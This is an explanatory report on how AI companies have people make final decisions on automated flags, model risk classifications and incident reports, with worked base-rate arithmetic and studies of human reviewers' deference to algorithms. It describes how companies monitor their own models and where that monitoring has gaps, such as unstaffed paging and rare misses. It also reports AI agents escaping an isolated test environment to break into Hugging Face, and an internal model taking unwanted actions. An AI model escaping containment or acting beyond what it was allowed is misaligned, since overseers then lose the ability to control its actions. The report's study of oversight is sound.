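# Human final authority over AI classifications and incident decisions

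## What is decided, and who decides it

Companies that build large AI models use automated systems to monitor the models and the people who use them. Some of these systems scan conversations for signs of violence or crime. Others measure how much harm a new model could help someone do, or track a model's actions during training. Any of them can raise a flag, an output indicating that a conversation, an account, a model's behaviour or an event may meet some criterion. Usually a person or a small committee then decides what the flag means. The arbiter is the person or body whose decision the organisation treats as final.

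These arbiters have quickly become more important. In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that a "small team" of reviewers could ban users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and that the company might report such users to the police. Al-Sibai complained in *OpenAI Says It’s Scanning Users’ ChatGPT Conversations* that the statement was short and vague. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had published a longer account of its review process and had, for the first time, put a model in its highest class of cyber risk. It had also faced the question of whether the law required it to report a break-in by its own AI agents.

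### One case, from flag to record

Suppose a ChatGPT user writes for several days about a grudge against a former employer, then asks when the building is least guarded. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process that would follow, which begins with automated detection. OpenAI uses several tools to check users' content and behaviour, including classifiers (programs that sort material into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

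Under OpenAI's rule, trained staff assess any account or conversation that the system flags. They work inside secure systems and have limited access to information about the user.

The reviewer reads the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can then find that the user has broken the rules or may carry out an act of violence, pass the case up for more detailed human review, or dismiss it as low risk. The decision about the building question depends largely on whether the user asked it for a crime novel, for a job as a security guard or as part of a plan to do harm.

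When OpenAI finds an offence that warrants a ban, it aims to cut off the user's access at once, and it may also close their other accounts and watch for new ones. Cases that show signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation. Staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with the difficult cases. When conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Passing a user's case to the police or another outside authority is called a referral.

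The last step is a record, and OpenAI has told the public least about it. The company describes detection, review and enforcement in some detail but doesn't mention what a reviewer writes down. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months after that. Periodic reports tend to give totals, and an outsider can't tell from those whether a reviewer read a particular conversation correctly.

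Some penalties are applied without a person's decision. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* (November 2026) explains that ChatGPT stops the conversation when it detects a request for child sexual abuse material, and that OpenAI may automatically impose a temporary suspension on the account. Repeated violations can lead to permanent closure, but only after a separate review.

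### Three kinds of decision

The decision that AI companies most often leave to an arbiter is probably what to do about a flagged user. For example, a reviewer concludes that someone has used ChatGPT to help plan an assault, and the company bans the account or makes a referral.

A model classification is the decision that a model has or has not reached a stated level of dangerous capability or risk. The levels come from a safety framework, a published policy in which a company links them to safeguards and to decisions about training and release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its first framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it defined levels of capability, matched each with protections, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR,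 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of them used capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them.

OpenAI's framework has two such thresholds, High and Critical, and on 1 September 2026 the company announced that its model Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model meets that threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

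Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known flaws. Because that material might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, it found new flaws and combined them into working attacks.

The threshold a model reaches determines when its safeguards must be ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. For Astra this meant delays, stricter isolation of the computers that ran it, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities, but not a ban. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)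 announced the model's release on 3 September, two days after the company published the classification.

OpenAI had started to act before it was sure whether Astra had critical cyber capabilities. After determining on 7 August that it might, the company required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks, which it connected with both the early evidence about Astra and a security breach in July. Treating a model as having reached a threshold without definite evidence is called precautionary classification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, reports that the company had done this with earlier models when it could not rule out that they had reached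 a threshold.

The July breach required another kind of decision, an incident determination, which establishes whether an event meets the definition of an incident and how severe it was. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The question was whether this counted as a "critical safety incident" under California law. A developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

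OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident under the company's response plan, and how severe it is. They then separately analyse whether any law requires a report. The company's definitions are broader than the law's, so an event can trigger a full internal response without creating a legal duty to report it.

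The Hugging Face breach seems to have been such an event. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argued that it was unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the breach, and that it arguably did not. Mission Local reported that a state official later told legislators the breach "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI had disclosed it anyway. If OpenAI had filed a report with the state, the public would have had no right to see it, because the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts these reports from California's public records law.

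### Discretion and defaults

Discretion is an arbiter's freedom to choose between outcomes that the criteria allow. OpenAI says its referral criteria are "flexible" because a person planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Anthropic also concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

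Both companies give reviewers discretion to handle cases that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria, which is sensible in a field that changes this fast. This makes decisions less consistent, because two conscientious reviewers may treat similar users differently without breaking a rule. Discretion also allows for an override, a human decision that departs from the automated output.

The default is what happens when the arbiter does nothing or cannot decide in time. In August 2026, OpenAI described an unusually exact default for the monitoring of its own models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams should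 pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

Under that default, the work stops when people are in doubt. External reporting has the opposite default, at least as OpenAI describes its procedure. The company prepares a report once it has determined that an incident is reportable, so no report goes out while that question is open. A default matters most in hard cases, where people are most likely to disagree or run out of time, so a company that chooses the default has settled many of those cases in advance.

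### Three meanings of "final"

A final decision may be one that nobody else in the organisation will revisit. In courts, finality is often conditional. A judgment stands unless someone appeals, and it settles the matter for both sides once the time for appeal has run out. In the strongest sense, a final decision binds even courts and regulators.

Decision-makers at AI companies have final authority only within their company. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations about safeguards for the company's models, and the leadership makes what OpenAI calls the "final decisions". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination", though some cases also need the board's approval.

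Users can appeal a ban or suspension, but OpenAI itself reviews the appeal and has the final say. Business Today notes that appealing does not automatically restore access. If a user never appeals, OpenAI treats the ban as settled, but it does not have the standing of an unchallenged court judgment.

Outside authorities can look at the same facts and reach their own view. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law with a model named GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The state attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In October the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces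 new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Allegations don't prove fault, but OpenAI could not end either dispute by citing its own decision.

Governments can also change what the arbiter has to decide. After the Hugging Face breach, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how the state might widen its reporting duty to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

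### Why a person has the last word

OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". People write about violence in fiction, history essays and political argument, and also out of fear. OpenAI also says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot by themselves establish that it has. The company therefore adds evidence from outside experts and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system, and reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment".

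Legal duties are another reason to give humans final authority, though they apply only in some cases. California's SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports. It does not cover people whom a chatbot company bans. The state's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical incidents. This supports human authority less directly, because someone at the company has to judge what those duties require in a given case.

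People may also find it easier to accept the closure of an account, or the release of a dangerous model, as legitimate if a person has considered the matter and can give reasons. But this argument does not favour the company's own staff in particular. In September 2026 California created a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quoted one of the sponsors, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework".

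A human arbiter, unlike a classifier, also gives the public someone to hold responsible. Anthropic makes a designated officer responsible for carrying out its policy. Engadget noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised publicly because the company had not alerted police to chat logs connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

Each of these reasons assumes that the person really decides, but the person may merely approve what software has decided. By the time a case reaches a reviewer, software has already chosen it from a very large number of others and may have ranked it too. OpenAI's new classifier for images of child abuse gives each picture a risk score, which helps reviewers choose what to examine first. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in early internal tests, the classifier could cut the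 number of images needing review by 48 per cent while finding roughly as many abusive ones. This spares reviewers much distressing work, but they never see the images the classifier passes over and so cannot correct its mistakes there.

Reviewers are tempted to agree with the classifier even in the cases that do reach them. Agreeing takes less time than overriding, and a reviewer who overrides a correct flag will have to explain why. Testing whether reviewers defer too readily means measuring how often they catch the classifier's mistakes, which requires experiments where someone already knows the right answers. A high rate of agreement would not prove that they do, since reviewers should agree with a good classifier most of the time.

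## How an automated flag reaches a person

A company influences which conversations its reviewers see by choosing how suspicious a conversation must look before anyone checks it and how much to spend on checking.

### Scores, thresholds and cascades

A classifier typically gives each conversation a score, for instance between 0 and 1. The company picks a score threshold, and any conversation that scores above it becomes a flag. (A score threshold is a number, whereas a capability threshold describes in words what a model can do.)

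*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tests a simple monitor of this type on mathematical reasoning and on conversations with users. One of its measures is the false alarm rate, the share of safe sequences that the monitor wrongly flags. People easily confuse this with the share of flags that are wrong, which can be very different. If dangerous conversations are rare enough, a detector that wrongly flags only one safe conversation in a thousand may still be wrong in nearly all of its flags.

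Accurate monitoring costs money. When a language model acts as the monitor, the company pays for every token it reads or writes, at prices that vary about tenfold between cheap and expensive models, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). Over a conversation of 100 messages of equal length, a monitor that checks each message separately reads 100 messages, while one that rereads the whole conversation whenever a message arrives reads the equivalent of 5,050. The extra reading can help because, as OpenAI points out, a message may seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a longer pattern.

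Activation probes are small classifiers that work on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Because the model computes those numbers anyway, a probe can take much less computation than a second language model that reads the conversation (*GateWatch*, 2026). But people find a probe's decisions hard to interpret. In one comparison in that paper, the most accurate probe had no rule that a person could read.

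Engineers often combine the two in a cascade, where a detector that needs little computing power examines everything and passes only the suspicious cases to one that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, traces this approach to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images. The first layer of that system rejected the vast majority of negative examples, so the heavy computing was used only on ambiguous ones. The paper also cites a 2025 system that put a probe in front of a language model and kept most of the model's performance while using little more computing power than the probe alone.

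According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both arrived at this design, though Anthropic's version examines the user's message together with the model's reply and Google DeepMind's examines only the message. An October 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) had already described a small model that would scan content and trigger a stronger one if it found anything suspicious, with human reviewers handling the edge cases.

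### From ten million conversations to 108

Companies run these systems on a very large scale. For example, OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reviews tens of millions of work sessions, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. At that scale, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a company's users have 10 million conversations, and in 10 of them the user is planning serious harm. The company's detector catches 90 per cent of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who picked a flag at random would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of finding a real case.

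The reason is the base rate, the frequency of dangerous conversations among all conversations. If *d* is the number of dangerous conversations, *h* the number of harmless ones, *s* the share of dangerous ones that the detector catches and *f* its false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are real is:

*d* × *s* / (*d* × *s* + *h* × *f*)

In the example *h* is about a million times as large as *d*, so even a tiny false alarm rate swamps the real cases.

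Reading 10,000 conversations at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. The company therefore adds a second automated stage, which keeps 90 per cent of the real cases that reach it and 1 per cent of the false ones. Reviewers then have about 108 cases to read, which takes 36 hours. Of these, 8 are real, or roughly one in 13.

About 2 of the 10 dangerous conversations never reach a person. The first detector misses one, and the second stage wrongly discards about one more on average. The arbiter's final authority therefore covers only the cases that the software forwards to a person.

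If 1,000 of the 10 million conversations were dangerous, the same detectors would send reviewers about 810 real cases and 100 false ones, so nearly nine files in ten would be real. A company therefore can't judge its detectors by how often reviewers confirm a flag unless it also knows roughly how common dangerous conversations are.

The company also has to test the second stage on conversations that the first stage has already flagged. Many of these will be crime fiction or angry jokes, which are harder to tell from real threats than a recipe request is. If the company tested the second stage on ordinary conversations, it would probably expect far fewer false alarms than its reviewers end up reading.

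### Moving the threshold

The company can catch more dangerous conversations by lowering the first detector's score threshold, but it will then also flag more harmless ones. The table continues the invented example with three thresholds. The second stage works equally well at each, and the fractions are averages.

| First threshold | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Cases sent to reviewers | Real cases among them | Hours of review |
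|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 of 10 | 1,000 | 16 | 6.3 | 5 |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 10,000 | 108 | 8.1 | 36 |
| Low | 9.9 of 10 | 100,000 | 1,009 | 8.9 | 336 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle takes about 17 extra hours of review for each additional real case found. Lowering it from middle to low takes about 370, and staff read the private conversations of about 1,000 harmless people instead of 100. Whether the low threshold is worth it depends on how bad a missed case would be, which the detector's scores don't measure.

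Lowering the first threshold also eventually stops helping. Even if the first detector caught all 10 dangerous conversations, only 9 would reach a reviewer, because the second stage discards a tenth of the real cases it receives.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes monitoring the company's own models with four automated layers, followed by a human response. The probes in the first layer are meant to catch as many risks as possible, even if this causes some false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes pass as harmless, in case they missed something.

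Random checks like these are good at revealing mistakes that a detector makes often, but much worse at catching a single rare case. In the invented example, a 5 per cent sample would contain about half a million conversations, but would have only a one in twenty chance of including the one that the first detector missed.

A company can also reduce false alarms without moving the threshold, by building a better detector. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor it had added after an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, took unwanted actions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the first version of the new safeguards as "deliberately conservative". The company then tuned them to interrupt people less, and OpenAI says it did so without weakening them. That is possible if the tuning made the monitor better at telling good behaviour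 from bad, but fewer interruptions alone would not show this, because raising the threshold would have the same effect.

### What waits in the queue

Flags that remain after the automated stages go into a queue. If the 10 million conversations in the example were one day's traffic, the company would need 36 hours of review every day. Three reviewers working eight hours each could do only 24. The backlog would grow by 12 hours a day, and after ten days a new case would wait about five days.

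Companies can shorten the wait for the most serious cases by sorting the queue by risk score. Cases near the bottom may then wait indefinitely, which in effect creates another, unannounced threshold. Reviewers can also leave a case waiting. OpenAI lets them "deprioritize" a flagged case as well as dismiss it, and a low-priority case in an overloaded queue may get no further attention.

The arbiter's decision also depends on what is in the file. For OpenAI's own models, software assembles much of it. NDTV Profit describes an investigative agent that reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to examine evidence. For sensitive work, another layer compares the agent's conversation records with network logs and past incidents before the system decides whether to alert a person. The responder saves time by starting with the software's account of what happened, but would need to go back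 to the logs to find out whether it had left something out.

When OpenAI's monitoring flags an agent that a customer is running, the case does not routinely go to a reviewer at OpenAI. The customer may receive an alert, but according to *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, the alert gives at most a category of concern, without a transcript or full investigation report. The customer has to check its own records to find out what the agent did. The guide also says that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review, not that anyone broke a rule.

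### The 30-minute rule

Even with a good file, a responder may not be able to tell whether a flag is real. OpenAI's scheme of 18 August 2026 has a pause rule for such cases involving the company's own models. After a top-priority alert, the work stops unless staff can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

The scheme's automated investigators examine a model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity for signs of problems such as data theft or unauthorised access. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the alert and the staff's check each took the full 30 minutes, the activity could continue for about an hour after the system detected it.

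In August, OpenAI required the monitoring scheme for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involved tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. By November, it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

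The 30-minute rule places the burden of proof on whoever wants the work to continue, so the work should pause if the evidence doesn't settle whether a flag is false. OpenAI also sets a high standard of proof, since a team is expected to pause even if it thinks the flag is probably false.

The 30-minute limit makes the rule stricter. If a responder needs an hour to check the logs properly, the work stops after 30 minutes, even if the flag looks doubtful by then, because nobody has shown that it is false. The responder can finish checking during the pause. With a two-hour limit, the same flag might never have interrupted the work.

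### The opposite default

OpenAI refers a user to the police when the user's conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, and otherwise takes no outside action. Its published process has no deadline after which an unresolved case goes to the police automatically.

Suppose the reviewers in the invented example read none of the 108 files. If the default were to report users unless someone had cleared them, the company would report 8 dangerous people and 100 harmless ones. If the default were to take no outside action, it would leave the 100 harmless people alone but also do nothing about the 8 dangerous ones.

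One way to choose between defaults is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false flag and *M* the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice whenever:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If ignoring a real security breach would do 99 times as much harm as a needless pause, a team should pause whenever the chance of a breach is above 1 per cent. If ignoring a real threat of violence would do nine times as much harm as sending the police to a harmless person, the company should call the police only if the chance of a real threat is above 10 per cent. These ratios are invented too. Before anyone reads the 108 cases, each has about a 7.5 per cent chance of being real, which is enough to justify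 action under the first ratio but not under the second.

Many people would say that a missed killing is far worse than nine needless police visits, which is a reason to call sooner, but a company that called at a 1 per cent chance would report all 108 users without reading a single file. The stronger argument for different defaults is that a company can restart a paused training run, usually with some delay, while nobody can undo a frightening or violent encounter with the police. But a missed attack can't be undone either, so this is a better argument for reading the files quickly than for leaving unread ones alone.

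### When nobody answers

A default to pause works only if someone is available to pause the activity or the software can do it alone. The August rule relied on teams that were "expected to" pause the activity. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the October post, explains that because of false alarms, the company does not page people at all hours for every kind of work. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any time. Paging for other activity is limited to working hours, except for internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where paging is off.

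Without round-the-clock paging, flagged work may in practice continue overnight, regardless of the written rule. Too many false alarms add to reviewers' workload and can also lead a company to switch off the pager on which its default depends. OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody rules out a critical alert within 30 minutes, so nobody would need to be awake. Some critical alerts can already pause the work automatically while people investigate.

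People can respond quickly when automated paging is on. High-priority security alerts at OpenAI now typically reach staff within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit. In September 2026, a model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened the isolation. The company also replayed the July break-in at Hugging Face with its new monitors, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. The September case is better evidence because OpenAI had improved its monitors after July and knew what the replay contained.

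In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room breaks down, the system refuses every request, a design engineers call "fail-closed", so the research stops until someone repairs the fault.

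Stopping a job does not reverse what it has already done. OpenAI's monitoring for customers runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold each action for approval. OpenAI warns developers that an agent may therefore finish an action before the monitor identifies a concern. The company advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions, which makes the agent wait until a person approves.

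## Whether human reviewers improve on the machine

A person who approves everything an agent asks for adds delay but no protection. Similarly, Article 22A of the UK GDPR treats a decision about a person as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added that wording, which has been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

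### The legal tests

When a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. An employee lacks the authority if their manager forbids overrides, and lacks the competence if they don't understand what a score measures.

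The ICO applied this test to recruitment software. Most employers it dealt with thought their managers made the decisions and the software only helped, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that many decisions were in practice automated. In one example, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

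By the same reasoning, a ban counts as a human decision if an OpenAI reviewer reads the user's file first, but as an automated one if the reviewer only glances at a risk score and clicks "ban". The law's safeguards would cover OpenAI's automatic suspensions only if losing a chatbot account affects someone about as seriously as a legal decision would, which is debatable.

The ICO is still consulting on its wider guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The law firm Burges Salmon notes that, under the draft, reviewers should be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks.

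The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from their biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing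 and border control.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service. A company's tool for flagging its own chatbot users is not obviously high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 may never apply to it.

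UK and EU law both focus mainly on whether a reviewer can change the outcome. A company could probably comply with either even if its reviewers made its decisions worse on balance. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers make decisions better or worse.

### People who follow wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people judging a language model's answers, which is close to what a reviewer at an AI company does. They gave 192 participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned the model freely and then could revise their answers. They knew that the model was usually right but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

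Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55 per cent to 71 per cent, but they were still less accurate than the model alone, which got 75 per cent right.

The model was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of those. Their overall accuracy was 71 per cent, so they must also have got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right. In 40 of the 72 successes, the participant noticed contradictions in the model's answers or pieced the right answer together by probing it in different ways, but in 20 the model simply gave the correct answer during the conversation.

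The same trade-off applies to any reviewer of yes-or-no outputs. If *a* is the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects and *b* the share of its right outputs that the reviewer spoils, the final accuracy is:

*a* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

This is better than the machine's own accuracy only if:

*c* / *b* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

To improve on a machine that is right 75 per cent of the time, a reviewer has to be more than three times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. The participants were about twice as likely. If the machine were right 95 per cent of the time, the reviewer would have to be more than 19 times as likely. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Today's models are probably right more often, which would make the reviewer's task harder.

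As a possible remedy, the researchers also had half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. These participants moved less towards the model's answer than the others and did better on the questions it got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference either.

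Professional training and experience don't remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The product was a simulation with a high error rate, so the size of the drop may not carry over to hospitals.

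Researchers found less sign of deference in an actual clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors received help from a chatbot before seeing patients. A classifier did little better than chance at telling those doctors' notes from the notes of doctors without the chatbot, so the doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison didn't test how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

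Explaining the machine's output to the reviewer has had disappointing results. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, with advice from an AI model. Adding analyses written by a language model did not significantly change participants' accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. Explanations can also make decisions worse. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. This is a reason for caution about the case summaries that OpenAI's investigative agent prepares for its staff, since a clear account of a mistaken flag may be more persuasive than the flag alone.

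### People who reject right answers

People also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to a language model and 74 per cent for those without it, which was not a significant difference. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access missed most of the possible benefit.

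*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that several recent studies found frequent overrides. In an older laboratory study it cites, people who received an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. How much people defer seems to vary widely between settings, so a company can't tell whether its reviewers defer too much or too little without measuring how often they do.

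Which outputs people override matters more than how many. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, which is worse than intervening at random. Overrides can also be unfair. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports that Kentucky judges, who saw a risk score before deciding whether to detain defendants awaiting trial, overrode low scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This would have made the final decisions unequal even if the score had treated the two groups alike.

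Employers influence overrides too. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In Poland, job centre advisers had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

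These findings are awkward for AI companies, because if employees favour their employer's interests when deciding on a loan, they may well do so when deciding whether to release a model. A reviewer who closes an account loses the company one customer, but a committee that gives a model a high risk rating may delay an important product.

### Where people knew more than the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise the results, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Adding people usually made the result worse than the AI's own when the AI was better than the people, but the combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI.

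The strongest evidence that combining human judgment with an algorithm can work comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial covering 4,681 children in a US county where teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could consult an algorithm that used past records to give a score from 1 to 20, based on the child's risk of entering foster care. The team could ignore the score.

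When the teams had access to the algorithm, children had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before. The teams had become better at choosing which families to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than similar children in the control group, and when they did investigate, they found an injury in roughly 11 per cent of cases instead of 6 per cent.

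The teams did not do this by obeying the score, since they investigated high-scoring children about as often as they had without it. They had the caller's account of what was happening now, which the algorithm lacked. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved them effort in piecing together the family's past, so they could think about whether something had changed.

The trial compared social workers with and without the algorithm, so it is good evidence that a machine can improve on people working alone, but weaker evidence that people improve on the machine. An algorithm-only group was legally and practically impossible, so Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have performed alone. They concluded that social workers with the tool would probably have done better than the algorithm alone, both in preventing harm and in treating groups equally.

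*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) came closer to testing whether people can catch errors. A technical fault had made a child-welfare tool show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

*Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, apparently the one by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which some of the judges, possibly a minority, made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. When the researchers gave a statistical model information that the algorithm didn't use, the model got better at predicting those judges' decisions but worse at predicting the decisions of judges who did badly. This suggests that the better judges had picked out the relevant parts of the extra information. The other judges had access to it too, so access alone is not enough.

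### What makes an override useful

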